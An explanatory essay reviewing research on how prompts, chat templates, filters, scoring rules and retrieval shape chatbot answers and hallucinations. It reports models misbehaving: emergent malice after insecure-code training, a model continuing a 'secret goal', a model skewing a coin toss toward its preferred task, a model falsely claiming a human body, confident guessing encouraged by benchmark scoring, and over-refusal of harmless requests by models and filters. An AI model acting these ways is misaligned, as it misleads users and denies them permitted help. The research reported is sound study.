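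Some otherwise puzzling experiments fit this well. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, this effect disappeared, although the code was essentially the same. A helpful assistant might supply insecure code on request, but adding it unasked suggests malice or incompetence. Shanahan's description of the distribution as "slightly skewed" also seems too mild given these results, since training on a narrow set of examples changed the model's responses on quite different subjects.

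### What unusual prompts do

If the assistant is a character in a script, it should appear when the text looks like a conversation with an assistant, and may disappear when the text looks like something else. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat template. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the request as a line in a programmer's notebook file and generated the rest of the file, including the version number of the programming language.

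The template doesn't always prevent this. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python. Programmers use that expression to mark where a program will insert a user's message, so the model apparently continued the program. In earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite, a model asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times eventually produced text resembling training data. A simple explanation for these replies is that the model continued the text, and the wrapper had failed to make a conversation the most likely reading of it. This explanation assumes less than treating the replies as a breakdown or a glimpse of something hidden, as a user might.

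The model can also keep speaking as the assistant but change the assistant's character. In one test, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, to the effect that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock goal of a rogue AI in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded this goal, and suggest that the model drew on familiar fiction about AI. The character can also be too human. Another Claude model, put in charge of vending-machine sales, offered to deliver a customer's order in person and claimed to be wearing a blazer and tie.

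Anthropic reports that a pattern of neural activity accompanies assistant-like behaviour in several openly available models. According to Marks and colleagues, pushing the activity away from this pattern made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, shifted the activity the same way without any tampering. On this evidence, a long and distressing chat could produce an alarming reply even if the developer's instructions never changed. Shanahan and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for the threats and declarations of love from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023.

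How a chatbot works limits how literally anyone should take its character's account of itself. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) discusses a chatbot that says "I often think about human history". The chatbots in the study did no computing between one reply and the next message, so the sentence could not describe thinking done in that time. Shanahan and Singler also reject the dismissive view that models merely recombine memorized phrases, since a web search often doesn't find the sentences a model writes. An alarming statement is not harmless just because it is treated as role play. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a system that can send email or move money can do real damage while playing a part.

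Marks and colleagues report results that are hard to explain by prediction alone. They wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin toss would decide its task, and cut the message off just before the result. Heads meant solving a probability puzzle, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model typically split about evenly. A good predictor of text should also have stayed close to even, because the words belonged to the user's turn and a coin toss doesn't depend on the model's preferences. Training had evidently changed how the model continues the user's text, as well as how it writes the assistant's.

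Some mistakes are also ones that no plausible character would make. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model is trying and failing to portray a consistent character, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and inhuman behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the theory explains an assistant's behaviour.

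Under this theory, training a model to deny knowledge might make it switch characters, a possibility that a developer could easily miss. Suppose a model can play one character who knows about events up to 2025 and another who knows only about events up to 2020, and it is trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to lie as the first character, or it might switch to the second, who honestly doesn't know. Either way, the user sees "I don't know", which doesn't mean the information is missing from the model.

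### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain confident errors without appealing to characters. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. By Shanahan and colleagues' test, the model was making the dates up.

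Part of the explanation concerns the first stage of training. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but no pattern links people's names to their birthdays. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with an apparently easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this task are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. They use the model as the judge by counting a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

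err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_judge is the share of statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and is normally small after the first stage.

Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training data. If we ignore leap years and the option of saying "I don't know", there is one valid date and there are 364 errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which make up half the test. Since δ is 0 in this case, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is how often a random guess at a birthday fails.

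For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once estimates how many are missing from the data altogether. The proof assumes the training data has no errors, so cleaning the data would not solve the problem. The model is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong because so many documents mention it.

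The errors in this proof come from fitting a distribution of text with limited data. The proof does not depend on predicting one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next word" does little to explain the errors. The result also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

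They argue that finished models still guess because of how developers score them. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away k points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when p(1 + k) is at least k, or

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

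Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. A model should answer if its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), and the two choices tie if its chance equals that threshold. Take a model that is 70% likely to be right. If k = 0, the threshold is 0 and answering earns 0.7 points on average, so the model should answer. It should also answer if its chance is only 1%. If k = 4, the threshold is 0.8 and answering loses half a point on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5), so the model should abstain, even though its knowledge is the same.

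Most tests set k at 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score it below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that reduces guessing can appear to make a model worse. LaMDA's ranking formula created a similar incentive inside a product by favouring specific and interesting replies over an admission of uncertainty.

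Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this by adding a check to four leading models of 2025 and running them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the results when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtracting one published score from another, so rounding may put them off by a point.

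| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro made about a third as many errors, but its score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would fall from 71% to 61%. Because the check is part of the wrapper, a developer could remove many confident errors without retraining the model, but the system would leave more questions unanswered and use roughly three times the computing.

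Telling the models about the penalty helped too. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, answering was worthwhile only above 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.) Kalai and colleagues report that at both levels all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three in four of the answers given were right. An instruction can therefore make a model more cautious, but these models were still badly overconfident.

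That experiment used finished models and did not train any under a different scoring rule, so the claim that present scoring keeps hallucination going rests on the argument about incentives. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Models can also differ enormously under identical instructions. When *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented microbes and allowed "NA" as an answer, the rate of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%.

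### Reliability and understanding

The reliability of a system's answers is a separate question from whether it understands them, but people can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. In Shanahan's example, Bob understands Alice's question but is often wrong about such things. An encyclopedia is usually right, even though it understands nothing.

In 2022 Shanahan wrote that a model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the text it predicts. Later research suggests this is too strong, at least if "sensitive" means that something inside the model varies with whether a statement is true. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that models' internal activity carries signals that help predict whether an answer is accurate and how uncertain the model is. Marks and colleagues describe a study that found a pattern of activity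 associated with a tendency to hallucinate. Strengthening that pattern made the model hallucinate more, so the pattern plays a causal role.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities were well calibrated, so options it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. Calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. If this holds more widely, some overconfidence comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant, and the base model's probabilities are a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence the assistant expresses. Multiple choice makes calibration easier, however, because the model only has to divide its probability among a few letters.

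Shanahan could accept all of this without saying that models have beliefs. He objected that a model cannot test its words against the world, and a signal learned from text does not give it that ability. An internal signal might track how often a statement appeared in training, which would make it a good guide to the truth about capital cities but a bad one about popular misconceptions. A developer could still use such a signal to decide when a product should decline to answer.

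The idea that these systems only appear to answer is harder to defend in mathematics. Shanahan treated reasoning separately from belief, because a logical argument is valid whatever it is about, and a model can produce one without access to the world. He wrote in 2022 that when a model seemed to reason correctly, it was mimicking well-formed arguments from its training data or prompt. He wondered whether larger models might match a theorem prover, a program that derives results by fixed logical rules, and whether anyone could trust them if they did.

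In 2026, AI models proved mathematical results that had been open problems, and separate proof-checking programs verified every step. The models may still have written these proofs one token at a time, but "mimicry" is a poor word for finding them, because nobody had written them before for the models to copy.

Proof checkers also largely resolve Shanahan's worry about trust. He thought people could fully trust a bare model's arguments only if they examined its internals and found a mechanism that followed the rules of logic. With a proof checker, they can trust the proof without knowing how the model found it. But few of the questions people ask chatbots have answers that can be checked this way. A proof checker cannot confirm a stranger's birthday, and a product that looks it up relies on documents that may be wrong.

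## Experiments on instructions and filters

Researchers can separate the effects of a model from those of its wrapper by keeping the parameters fixed and changing only the text around a question. Some have given base models a prompt instead of further training, and others have given different instructions to models already trained as assistants. Researchers have to measure filters differently, because filters control what reaches the model or the user without changing how the model writes.

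### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

In 2021, Anthropic tried a hidden script like Shanahan's, but much longer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. When the prompt was placed before the user's first message, a base model continued in the same style. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much planning, before they had any tests to score it with. The assistant does not refuse a dangerous request in any of the conversations.

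The team then wrote about 200 comparisons, each with a better and a worse reply to the same query. Long replies tend to be improbable whatever the query, so the researchers measured how much the query raised each reply's probability:

score = log [P(reply | query) / P(reply)]

Suppose the query raises one reply's probability from 0.001 to 0.004 and another's from 0.01 to 0.02. The first reply scores higher because its probability has quadrupled, even though the second is still more likely.

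With the prompt, the models gave the better reply the higher score more often, and the benefit grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. The models also improved on the comparisons about harm, although the prompt had not shown them how to refuse. They did best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them. It is apparently easier for a model to pick the more honest of two written replies than to write an honest reply itself.

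The researchers also moved the prompt into the model, using a method they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original made with it, by minimising

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's. This method differs from training on the prompt. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Training a model on that list makes it better at predicting counting sequences, but it won't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

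On many tests the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one, and human raters preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. Instructions can therefore be put in the wrapper or trained into the parameters with nearly the same effect, and a user could not tell from a reply which method was used. However, Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits. A model that imitates an honest assistant may still imply that it can book a flight when it is not connected to a booking system.

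Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested whether a prompt could replace fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's request, consisting of a system prompt and three sample exchanges. The sample answers engage with the question, usually list numbered points, and end with a short summary. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement of the replies to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of the replies to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

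| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues also had the tuned version of the smallest Llama model write an answer, then checked which token its base model would have chosen at each point, given the same text so far. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". They concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

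Counting tokens may understate the difference between the models. The base model received the tuned model's opening words each time, and those words strongly influence what follows. A single token can also reverse an answer. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the Mistral base model with URIAL gave the new name, while the tuned Mistral said the name had not changed.

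### What later tests of base models found

URIAL did less well on a standard test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran it on MT-Bench, where answers to requests and follow-up questions are scored out of 10. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters averaged 6.40 with URIAL, and its tuned version averaged 8.74. The GPT-4 base model averaged 6.50 with URIAL, and the version OpenAI released in March 2023 averaged 8.99. Much of the GPT-4 gap came from the follow-up questions, where the base model scored 5.04 and the released one 9.03.

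URIAL's samples each contain one question and one answer, so the base model had no example of a longer conversation. When Zhao and colleagues extended the samples to two turns, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-up questions. Its tuned version scored 7.73.

Part of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature to 0 and penalised repetition. With those settings, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned model did about equally well at every setting the researchers tried. Tuning therefore seems to protect a model against poorly chosen settings, whose effects a developer might otherwise mistake for a weakness in the model.

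When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the sample answers so that each followed the wrong question, Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04 with three samples. Llama 3.1's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13 with six samples, far below the 6.25 it had scored with none.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much a base model lacks by looking for the shortest program that would bring it to a given score. They counted any prompt, training data or new parameters as part of the program. On school mathematics problems, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

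Prompts gave the best results among the very shortest programs, but the gains were modest. The base models needed far longer programs to reach their highest scores, about 6 gigabytes for one of them. Once developers had trained the models as assistants, programs longer than about 1,250 bytes made little further difference. That training included the test's training examples, which may explain part of the effect. These results fit OpenAI's suggestion that InstructGPT's training mostly unlocked what GPT-3 could already do, though unlocking a model's abilities can take a very large program.

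Tuning can also make facts harder to retrieve. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) entered a contest in which a model had to supply facts stored in its weights, such as the area of a lake or the city where someone died. Nearly a fifth of the items had no valid answer, and returning nothing earned full marks for those. To get a lake's area, Khalil and Mourad gave the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B several complete sentences about the areas of other lakes and an unfinished one about the lake in question. They sampled many continuations and kept the answers that recurred. This system scored 0.684 overall, compared with 0.568 for the tuned version used through its chat format.

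On 100 questions about area, the base model got 88% right. The tuned model got 59% in chat and 58% when given the same unfinished sentences as the base model, so the chat format did not cause the drop. The previous generation of Gemma, at the same size, dropped only from 72% to 64%, so the loss depended heavily on the training run.

The base model gave the correct area at least once in 8 to 12 attempts for 95% of the questions, while the tuned model did so for only 69%. Khalil and Mourad say that the tuned model "forgot" facts. The drop is good evidence that the facts became hard to retrieve, but a fact can be missing from a dozen attempts and still be in the parameters.

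In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six base models and their tuned versions. The classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several of the base models still answered badly when asked directly, and further training fixed their answers. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the same kind of training made the answers worse on average. A tuned model may therefore answer wrongly about something it represents correctly.

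The chat template separately affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model without its template, and the tuned model with it. They calculated the calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives an answer and how often such answers are right. Tuning added 13.1 percentage points to this error, and the template added another 2.7.

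The researchers then showed the tuned models a question with an answer already filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models gave the same answers 16 to 27 points more confidence when they appeared in the assistant's turn. A developer who wants a model to check its work could therefore present the draft as the user's, without retraining the model. The models would still be overconfident, because most of the error comes from the tuning.

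### How far scores depend on the set-up

Instructions can also determine whether a scoring program recognises an answer. PayPal's Augur system takes a description of a planned change to a product or policy and recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) ran one fine-tuned model on the same 11 cases with two prompts. The model scored 73% with the prompt that Augur uses and 0% with a more generic one.

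The generic prompt led the models to produce labels outside the five, such as "rollback", and the scoring program marked them all wrong. The 0% is therefore weak evidence about the model's judgment, and the 73% is only eight of 11 cases. In a larger, more informative comparison on 50 cases, the researchers added a passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%.

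Before the researchers added the definitions, all three had recommended "mitigate" far too often. PayPal's own model, which had led them at 62%, rose to 78% with the definitions. It was now slightly behind Sonnet, and its score no longer differed significantly from any of the three in statistical tests. Someone choosing a model from the first set of scores would have mistaken a gap in the prompt for a difference between the models. Even the second set is uncertain, since Opus scored 68% in one session and 80% in another under nominally identical conditions. Opus had also helped the researchers decide the correct answers.

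The set-up matters for the strongest models too. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the system must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor Augur tests question answering, so these results don't show how much the set-up affects a chatbot's factual errors.

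A closer case comes from a company that sells AI agents. In *Humains-Junior*, Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) had models answer questions from a supplied document, and added instructions to look for gaps and conflicts before answering. On the first 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 88.3% to 93.3% with the instructions. GPT-4o reached 85.3%, which the researchers report as a gain of 11.8 points, but their baseline seems to be its score on a different set of 500 questions. GPT-4o scored 78% on the same 100 questions without the instructions, so the gain was about 7 points.

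The researchers also tried the instructions on Phi-3.5-mini, a much smaller model, and found no statistically significant effect. Training the model to follow the procedure added little by itself, but the training and the instructions together raised its score by 17.7 points. Because neither the training nor the instructions helped much alone, the improvement can't be divided neatly between the model and the wrapper.

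### What happens inside the model

Scores show whether an instruction changed the output, but not how. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked inside 17 openly available chat models (1.5 to 72 billion parameters) as they processed 100 questions under 20 system prompts.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer below into new ones. Usama and Chang recorded these numbers for every question, with and without a system prompt, and compared the two recordings using centred kernel alignment. This measures how closely the pattern of similarities among the tokens in a layer matches between the recordings. The score is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers counted a layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. The table gives the average share of altered layers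 in the 14 smaller models.

| Type of instruction | Example | Layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Answer as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% |
| Subject | Be a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | Never give harmful information | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The three largest models followed the same order. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, persona prompts altered 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts 9.1%. Across all models, the overall share of layers altered ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo 2. Prompt length did not explain the pattern, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

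Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this helps to explain why such instructions often fail. Their measurements do not establish this, because the 100 questions were ordinary ones that gave the models nothing to refuse. A careful assistant and a reckless one should answer an ordinary history question in much the same way, so a safety instruction should change little, whereas an instruction to answer as a Shakespearean actor affects almost every word.

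One of the four "safety" prompts tells the model that it has no restrictions. Its effects across the layers closely matched those of the other three, with a correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang treat this as a sign that permission and prohibition work through the same pathway, but it could equally mean that there was nothing for either instruction to change.

The measure also records how much a layer changed, but not what changed or whether the change mattered. Usama and Chang cite earlier work in which a single direction in a model's internal activity controlled whether it refused. If that finding is right, a very small change could turn an answer into a refusal. The prompts Usama and Chang used were also only a sentence or two long, while prompts in products often run to thousands of words.

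The researchers connected their measure to behaviour in two ways. Models with more altered layers gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts (a rank correlation of 0.76), but this compares different models, so it does not show that a deeper kind of instruction is more effective. They also gave each model programming requests and replaced the activity in its five most altered layers with activity recorded without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the proportion of code in the reply more than replacing the activity in the five least altered layers did. The most altered layers therefore affect the form of an answer, but the experiment did not involve refusals. To learn whether safety instructions work, researchers would need to run the same comparison on harmful requests and count how often the models refused.

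### False alarms in filters

A filter can be right about nearly every request it sees and still be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose 0.1% of requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 1,094 blocked requests, of which about 91% are harmless. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

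harmless share of blocked requests = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + dh]

The result depends heavily on h. If a developer tests the same filter on a collection that is half harmful and half harmless, only about 1% of the blocked requests will be harmless. The filter will look excellent in the test, but most of the people it stops in the product will have done nothing wrong. Catching more of the harmful requests barely helps, because even if the filter caught all 100, about 91% of the blocked requests would still be harmless. To lower that share much, a developer has to reduce f.

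Models also refuse harmless requests without any separate filter. Lin and colleagues found that the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would not suggest a twist for a murder mystery. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem with 250 safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with Meta's standard system prompt and fewer than half as many without it, so the wrapper caused many of these refusals.

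Newer filters block far fewer ordinary requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a filter aimed mainly at requests for help with weapons of mass destruction raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real conversations. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next version. These figures are not comparable with the 38%, because the XSTest requests were chosen to provoke mistakes. If f in the example above fell from 1% to 0.05%, the filter would block about 50 harmless requests along with the 95 harmful ones, and the harmless share of blocked requests would drop from 91% to about 34%.

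A filter's mistake can also look like deliberate censorship. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, break off with an error message and end the conversation. Some users suspected that a powerful person had arranged for the name to be blocked. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name, and the company soon fixed the error.

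In *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, Edwards (2024) reported that several other names had the same effect. The names caused no trouble when developers used OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT, so the fault was in the product's filter, not the model. One of the names belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT produced false statements that he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking his name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the falsehood, but also from giving any accurate information about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

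## Experiments on retrieval

A product that searches for documents can give a wrong answer because the search missed the evidence, the model misused it, or the documents were wrong. Researchers separate these causes by recording or choosing the passages the model receives.

### Accuracy with and without the evidence

A simple formula divides a system's accuracy between the search and the model:

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

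Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the necessary evidence, a₁ is the system's accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is its accuracy on the others. Suppose the search succeeds for 80% of questions, and the system answers 90% of those correctly and 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. Raising r to 90% would add 7 points, the extra 10% of questions times the difference between a₁ and a₀. When a model can answer most questions without the evidence, a₀ is high and better search adds little.

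The formula doesn't distinguish between declining the other 24% of questions and answering them wrongly, because the system's accuracy is the same either way. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) measured wrong answers and declined questions separately in 27 systems, which combined three search methods, three small models and three sets of questions. On a set of real Google queries, one search method found the necessary passage 34.7% of the time. Using that search, the models Apertus and Qwen3.5 answered 23.9% and 24.3% of the questions correctly. But Apertus declined only 2.8% of the questions, while Qwen declined 35.5%, so Apertus answered about 73% wrongly and Qwen about 40%.

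With the evidence in front of them, Apertus was right 40% of the time and Qwen 46%. Without it, the figures were 15% and 12%, because Qwen declined about half of those questions and so gave up some lucky guesses. (The shares of wrong answers are probably somewhat too high, since the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer.)

A better search can lead to more wrong answers. Replacing Qwen's keyword search with a mixture of keywords and vectors raised r from 24% to 35% and accuracy from 21.5% to 26.6%. But Qwen also became less likely to decline when the evidence was missing, and wrong answers rose from 35% to 43% of the total. Perhaps the better search found passages so close to the subject that Qwen treated them as evidence.

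### How much retrieval helps

Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy when the documents are good. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial products and a model without documents on 1,000 short factual questions, and repeated the test three times. The researchers collected one web page for each question and loaded all 1,000 pages into every product. The last column of the table covers 18 questions whose answers turned out to be missing from the pages.

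| System and model | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Answered when the pages lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents (GPT-5.4) | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the large gain between them comes from the wrapper. The gain is probably larger than most products could achieve, because the search had to choose among only 1,000 pages, nearly all of which the researchers had picked to answer one of the questions.

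The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they differed greatly when the documents didn't contain the answer. Google's product answered in 53 of 54 such trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in nine. With only 18 questions, the difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai could be chance, but the gap between those two and Google is too large for that. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, but Do Rosario and colleagues counted even those as failures because the products were supposed to answer from the documents. Someone asking about public facts might be glad of the correct answers, but would also have received 20 false ones.

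All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They released their logs, and their product came last of the three on their main score, which subtracted four points for each wrong answer. It did best on the missing-answer questions that the paper emphasises. The researchers told the Google and OpenAI products to rely on the documents and to decline if the answer wasn't there, but Google's product answered even when it wasn't. CustomGPT.ai's product did not get this instruction because its platform had no place for it.

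Part of the difference may come from the search step. Excluding the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times, and its search had returned no citations in 258 of those cases. Google's search attached passages to almost every question. The model probably matters too. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash never declined when asked for a fact without being given documents, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more often on harder questions. Running a different model inside Google's product would show how much the search and the model each contributed.

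### Evidence lost before the model answers

Many errors occur before the model writes anything. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a typical retrieval system and used a program to trace 832 wrong answers to the first stage that failed. The program attributed 239 to how the system split documents, 262 to the search, and 59 to reranking, in which a second model reorders the search results and discards the lowest-ranked. It attributed the other 272 to the model that wrote the answer.

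In one example, a user asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", because the name was in the previous passage. The search ranked this passage too low, and the model gave a vague answer about location and climate.

The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model. Errors from the first three stages fell from 560 to 246, while errors from the model rose from 272 to 288. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 83% with the same model. The counts by stage are rough, because the program that assigned errors to stages agreed with human reviewers in only 58% of cases. It attributed errors to the model more often than the reviewers did, so the model's true share may be smaller.

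The size of the pieces matters as well. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) split documents into 80-token pieces and discarded very short leftovers. This removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions before any search took place. Using 140-token pieces removed the answers to only three.

Users' wording also affects r. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) tested a system that finds repair instructions for a large industrial installation. The right passage was among the first four results for 41% of accurate questions and 19% of inaccurate ones. Replacing the model that writes the answers would not change either figure.

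### When the documents are not enough

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google, calls a set of passages sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage placing Ali in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition does not require the supported answer to be true, so researchers can apply it without knowing the correct answer.

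The researchers labelled 115 difficult examples by hand and tested several models on them. The table gives the results for four.

| Model | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
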